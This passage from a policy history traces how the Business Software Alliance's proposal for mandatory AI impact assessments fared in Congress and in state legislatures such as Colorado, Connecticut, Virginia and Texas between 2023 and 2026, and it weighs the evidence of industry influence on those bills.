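Other witnesses and some senators asked for protections that BSA had left out. They were mostly discussing AI regulation in general, so they criticized BSA only by implication.

Hickenlooper raised the problem of self-assessment in a written question, observing that company review boards are made up mostly of employees and may not include independent experts. Espinel described how such boards work but did not say whether outsiders should sit on them. BSA argued to Cruz that internal staff can examine sensitive information. That is a reason for a company to do the first review itself, but it does not rule out a second review by someone else.

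Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist at Harvard who testified alongside Goodloe in December, wanted the government to help develop a community of independent algorithmic auditors. She recommended giving them secure access to models and investing in education for exercises such as red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. Her plan would address some of BSA's objections to outside audits, because public money could help build the profession and secure access would reduce the risk to trade secrets. BSA had allowed for audits later, so Congress could have required internal assessments immediately and outside audits once standards existed.

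Chowdhury also proposed testing whether an AI system for a high-risk use does better than the existing system would with an equal investment in improving it. She proposed it for federal agencies, but a bank could use the same test. None of BSA's topics for an impact assessment requires a company to consider whether it needs AI at all.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor on the same panel, did not favor heavy regulation and opposed licensing AI models. But he wanted mandatory reporting of harm from AI, like the systems for medical devices and cybersecurity. His examples of harm included wrongful loan denials and biased hiring algorithms. The reports would help regulators decide which companies to investigate, which was a weak point in BSA's plan. Krishnan had suggested a similar system to the Senate, modeled on the teams that collect reports of software vulnerabilities and circulate fixes.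 If one bank found a fault in a scoring system, other banks using it could hear about it.

Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, argued in his written answers to the Senate that regulation should protect rights and not rely only on managing risk. He wanted companies to ask people's permission before using their personal data to train AI. Kak's organization, the AI Now Institute (2023), published her House testimony as a statement on data minimization, the principle that companies should collect only the personal data they need. Unlike a duty to assess risks, such a limit would apply however well a company had documented its reasons for wanting more data.

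Cantwell came closest to asking what an injured person could do. She feared that a discriminatory rule could remain in a machine learning system for years without anyone understanding it, and she called this "online redlining", after the practice of denying loans to Black neighborhoods. An annual assessment might catch such a rule, but Cantwell wanted a privacy law with "a forceful bright line" against discrimination, to provide grounds for action when someone suffered substantial harm.

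BSA's three requirements would not have given a rejected applicant a new right to sue, appeal or see the assessment. The ADPPA's ban on discriminatory uses of data could have filled part of this gap, though not against the service providers Espinel wanted to exempt.

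## What became of the idea in federal and state bills, 2023 to 2026

Congress never passed the law BSA wanted. Colorado passed a similar law in 2024, then replaced it in 2026 with one that imposes different duties. BSA's requests to Congress had also changed by the summer of 2026.

### Three bills in Congress

On September 21, 2023, nine days after Espinel's Senate testimony, three Democrats reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. BSA (2023) called mandatory impact assessments for high-risk AI "the right overall approach" but doubted that the bill was workable. It asked for clear rules that reflected the different roles of developers and deployers, but did not list the bill's faults. Disclosure was probably another problem for BSA, because companies would have had to send the FTC regular summaries of their assessments. The bill never reached a committee vote.

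In November, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill she had mentioned to Espinel, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. It divided AI into two tiers. "High-impact" systems were those that made decisions about housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance, which is BSA's list without public accommodations. A company using one would have had to report on it to the Commerce Department before launch and every year after. Self-certification applied only to the other tier, "critical-impact" systems such as those controlling critical infrastructure. The bill included many elements of BSA's proposal, but it also required the routine reports to a regulator that BSA had argued against. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

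BSA kept impact assessments on its agenda in 2024. Axios reported that BSA staff met members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee to discuss AI and privacy. It considered action that year unlikely because of the elections and fights over government funding.

The effort to require impact assessments through a federal privacy law soon failed. In April 2024 Maria Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who had disagreed over the ADPPA, published a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. It kept the ADPPA's impact assessments and design evaluations for algorithms. A June revision dropped them, along with the civil rights provision, and the House committee then canceled its vote on the bill.

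### Connecticut and Colorado

State legislatures moved faster, and BSA had approached them early. On September 29, 2023, it briefed the National Conference of State Legislatures. Its slides, *AI Snapshot* (2023), cover the roles of developers and deployers, risk management programs, impact assessments and the reuse of privacy procedures. Public certification, the third of BSA's federal requests, was largely absent from its state lobbying. No slide is about it, and BSA's later letters to lawmakers in Colorado, Texas and Massachusetts do not ask for it.

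James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, introduced SB 2 in February 2024. It would have required risk management programs, impact assessments, and reasonable care by developers to protect people from discrimination, according to DataGuidance's *Bill concerning AI receives joint favorable report* (2024). BSA praised the bill in *Connecticut AI Bill Takes Workable Approach* (2024) and thanked Maroney for working with industry and civil society. The state Senate passed versions of SB 2 in 2024 and 2025, but Governor Ned Lamont opposed them and the House did not vote on either.

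Colorado's SB 24-205 drew on the Connecticut bill. BSA (2024) wrote to the chair of the committee considering it on April 24. It supported the bill's focus on high-risk uses, the separate roles, the risk management programs and the impact assessments. It also welcomed enforcement by the attorney general alone, with no right for individuals to sue. But it wanted five changes:

- limit "consequential decisions" to whether a person gets a service, leaving out its cost and terms
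- stop requiring developers to explain how someone can monitor a system in use
- remove the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general
- remove the section on developers of general-purpose AI models
- put clear duties in the statute so that the attorney general would not need to write broad rules

BSA got one of its requests in full when lawmakers removed the section on general-purpose models from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). They also changed the definition of a consequential decision to cover the "provision or denial" of a service, as BSA had suggested, but kept cost and terms in the definition. Under BSA's wording, the law would not have covered a bank that approved every applicant but charged Black borrowers more.

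The other three requests failed. BSA argued against the reporting duty on the grounds that one deployer's discriminatory use of a system does not make every other use discriminatory. That is true, but the discrimination may come from the model that all the deployers use.

In May 2024, Colorado enacted the bill, the country's first comprehensive state AI law. The table compares it with BSA's proposal and with the Virginia bill that followed.

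| | BSA's 2023 proposal | Colorado SB 24-205 | Virginia HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Housing, employment, credit, education, public accommodations, health care, insurance | Housing, employment, financial services, education, health care, insurance, legal services, essential government services | Included education, employment, financial services, health care and legal services |
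| Separate duties for developers and deployers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk management program | Developers and deployers | Deployers | Deployers |
| Impact assessment | Every year, by both | Every year, by deployers, using documents from developers | Required |
| Public certification | Yes | No, but developers had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems | No |
| Regulator's role | FTC could review assessments in an investigation | Attorney general could request documents, and companies had to report discrimination | Attorney general alone would enforce the law |
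| New right for individuals to sue | No | No | No |

Colorado's law also contained protections that BSA had not proposed. Companies had to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers had to tell people about the system before a decision and give the main reasons for an unfavorable one. They also had to review each system every year to make sure it was not discriminating. Under BSA's list of topics, a bank could have completed its assessment without checking for discrimination.

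On May 8, 2024, in *Colorado AI Bill Requires Continued Work to Implement*, BSA encouraged policymakers to use the law's rulemaking process to clarify companies' roles. Two weeks earlier, it had asked for a law that would need little rulemaking.

BSA kept lobbying after Colorado's AI law passed. BSA's *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), a set of slides for the state's AI task force from September, again lists impact assessments and risk management programs among the law's good features. BSA's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a marked-up copy of the law submitted in December, keeps the annual assessments but removes the duty to report discrimination. It also narrows the definition of high-risk AI to systems that someone specifically designed or modified to make consequential decisions.

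Like Espinel's October 2023 wording, this definition would exempt the maker of a general-purpose chatbot if a recruiter used the chatbot to rank résumés. The recruiter's employer might still have duties, because BSA's definition of a modification includes deploying a system for a new purpose.

### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's legislature narrowly passed HB 2094 in February 2025. The bill required risk management and impact assessments, according to *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025) explains that the bill referred to the NIST framework as a model for deployers' programs. Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) describes the bill as friendlier to industry than Colorado's law, with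 narrower definitions and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

Business and consumer privacy groups both criticized the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) said nobody had analyzed how the liability and impact assessment rules would affect smaller businesses. Consumer privacy groups, in a letter published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), supported the bill's goal but opposed the bill unless lawmakers strengthened it.

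Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24, calling it a "burdensome" framework that could undermine growth, according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). BSA (2025) said the bill had "focused on the right set of issues", but BSA did not criticize the veto. It thanked Youngkin for his careful consideration and said leaders in both parties increasingly felt that policymakers should be cautious about regulating AI. This response was much less urgent than BSA's earlier "Do not wait", even though the bill contained two of the three things Espinel had asked Congress to require.

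In January 2024 a Texas legislative caucus led by Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, asked for recommendations on AI. BSA (2024) wrote to Capriglione on March 15, supporting impact assessments and opposing third-party audits. The draft bill he released in October limited regulation to high-risk systems, an idea that came from the responses to the caucus's request, according to Industry Insider's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*. It would have required deployers to complete an assessment twice a year and distributors to recall or disable systems they suspected of breaking the rules. By January 2025 the bill also gave individuals a narrow right to sue, according to Orrick's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025).

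Little of this survived in the version that Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 22, 2025, which bans certain uses of AI, such as manipulating people into violence or self-harm. It prohibits discrimination only if it is intentional, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. Employers do not have to carry out impact assessments, according to K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025). An employer whose hiring software unintentionally ranks older applicants lower would not break this law, which does not require employers to check for such effects.

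### Evidence of BSA's influence

The state bills resembled BSA's proposal, but their sponsors could have found the main ideas elsewhere. The EU's AI Act also regulates by level of risk, and Orrick described the early Texas bill as modeled on it. Maroney had already sponsored Connecticut's privacy law, which included its own assessments. The ADPPA and the Algorithmic Accountability Act predated all the state bills.

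There is better evidence that Workday, a BSA member, influenced state bills. In early 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported that Workday had shared a confidential model bill with state lawmakers. Bills in six states, including Connecticut, contained language closely resembling it, and key parts of Connecticut's matched it almost word for word. Maroney confirmed that Workday had sent him the model and that he had considered its ideas. Workday said publicly that it had contributed to a California bill by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The company said it had not lobbied on AI governance in two of the six states, Illinois and Rhode Island, so lawmakers there may have copied another state's bill.

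Workday's model bill covered only tools developed or modified to be the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision. Critics told The Record that an employer could escape the law by asserting that a person made the final choice. Rejected applicants might never learn that software had scored them, and without outside audits nobody could challenge the employer. Workday defended the distinction, saying that in some decisions an informed person remains in control and accountable.

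The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told Colorado senators in testimony dated the same day as BSA's letter that parts of their bill also matched Workday's model almost word for word. CDT added that the Connecticut working group that helped shape the original legislation had four industry representatives and none from labor unions or civil rights groups.

This does not establish that BSA shaped the bills. The Record does not mention the association, and Workday, a BSA member, may have lobbied without coordinating with it. Both wanted similar rules, including impact assessments, no outside audits and a focus on systems built for consequential decisions. They may have worked out these positions together, since BSA developed its 2021 framework with its members, but they could also have reached them separately because they shared a commercial interest.

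The evidence that BSA itself influenced the bills is weaker. In Texas, BSA sent its views to the sponsor, Capriglione, who had asked for recommendations, and his draft then adopted one of its main points. But other groups could have made the same point, and Capriglione ignored BSA's preference for annual assessments. In Colorado, lawmakers made one change that BSA had requested, and part of another, within weeks of the request. But when BSA proposed removing the general-purpose section, it asked them to follow the latest version of Connecticut's bill, so they may simply have been copying Connecticut.

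Colorado's final text also shows that industry's influence was limited. The April bill covered only systems "specifically developed and marketed" or modified for consequential decisions. CDT argued that vendors could avoid coverage by putting a disclaimer in their marketing. The final law dropped the limit, and BSA's December edits would have restored a similar one. These bills also had support outside industry. EPIC backed the Connecticut bill in its *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2*, while asking for stronger protections.

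BSA probably affected some details of Colorado's legislation and helped make impact assessments acceptable to lawmakers who worried about business opposition. Workday's influence on the Connecticut text is much better documented.

### Colorado replaces its law

At least 20 other states considered bills modeled on Colorado's in 2025, but many stalled after opposition from the technology industry, MLex reported. That spring, Robert Rodriguez, the main sponsor of Colorado's law, proposed amending it. According to Jenkins in *BSA Calls for Consideration of Further Changes to Colorado AI Bill*, BSA said his amendments kept "key obligations" while making parts of the law more workable. The amendments failed, and at a special session in August, BSA opposed another one because it would have extended the rules beyond AI. Lawmakers at that session postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

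A working group then proposed shifting companies' duties from assessments before use to steps after an unfavorable decision, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Working Group Proposes Revamping Colorado AI Act*. The firm said the proposal favored clear rules over "papering defenses", meaning assessments and risk frameworks. Adam Thierer had made a similar complaint to the Senate in 2023.

The legislature introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026. In *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), BSA welcomed provisions that would end the requirement that companies make disclosures to the attorney general and reduce what developers had to disclose. But it objected that the bill could make developers liable under the state's anti-discrimination law for customers' decisions that the developers could not see or control. BSA preferred clear duties for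 each company, or a duty of care with a list of steps that would satisfy it. It did not ask the legislature to keep impact assessments.

SB 26-189 became law, and it appears to have dropped mandatory assessments. The state's draft rules of October 2026 deal mainly with how individuals are treated, judging by the objections in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. People could see the personal data behind a decision, correct errors in that data, and have the decision reviewed by a trained person with authority to overrule it. The rules would take effect on January 1, 2027, although the attorney general has said early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

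The draft also addresses the loophole that critics saw in Workday's model. If a person reviews the software's output and the decision matches it, the rules presume that the software materially influenced the decision unless the company shows otherwise. Crenshaw objected that a reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That will sometimes be true, but the company, unlike a rejected applicant, has the records to prove it.

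For someone refused a loan, these rights are more useful than an assessment in the bank's files, but they are less useful for finding patterns. An applicant can correct a wrong income figure without learning that the system gives lower scores to everyone in their neighborhood. An annual review of all the bank's decisions might have revealed this.

### The federal push to override state laws

BSA had always preferred a single national law, and from 2025 federal policymakers turned to blocking state AI laws. That year the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill (Maurer, 2025, *States to Lead AI Workplace Regulation After Federal Ban Fails*). In December President Trump issued an executive order that sought to override state AI laws, and BSA (2025) welcomed its emphasis on a national approach.

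In January 2026 BSA (2026) proposed a compromise to Congress, "preempt with precision". Federal law would override state law only on the particular AI issues where Congress set a national approach. This would be narrower than a general ban, and it would require Congress to write some rules of its own.

In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered unduly burdensome. States would keep some generally applicable laws and control over their own use of AI, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) noted that the framework included no detailed audit mandates. Espinel praised Trump's leadership in BSA's *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (2026).

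In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft AI bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban might not cover a state law on how employers use hiring software, since such a law targets use rather than development. The draft's main requirements apply to the most powerful models, whereas BSA's proposal concerned ordinary software that makes important decisions about people.

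States were moving in the same direction. In December, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reported that Illinois had passed a law requiring independent audits of certain large AI developers. BSA had spent years arguing that the standards for such audits did not exist.

As late as September 2025, BSA (2025) told Massachusetts lawmakers that it supported requiring risk management programs and impact assessments from companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI. Its priorities for Congress had changed by July 14, 2026, when it wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to its summary of the letter, BSA (2026) asked for targeted transparency requirements, technical standards for tracing the origin of content, narrow safeguards for the most advanced models and a national standard that overrides state laws. It still wanted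 rules based on risk and each company's role, which could include impact assessments, but it did not mention them in the summary.
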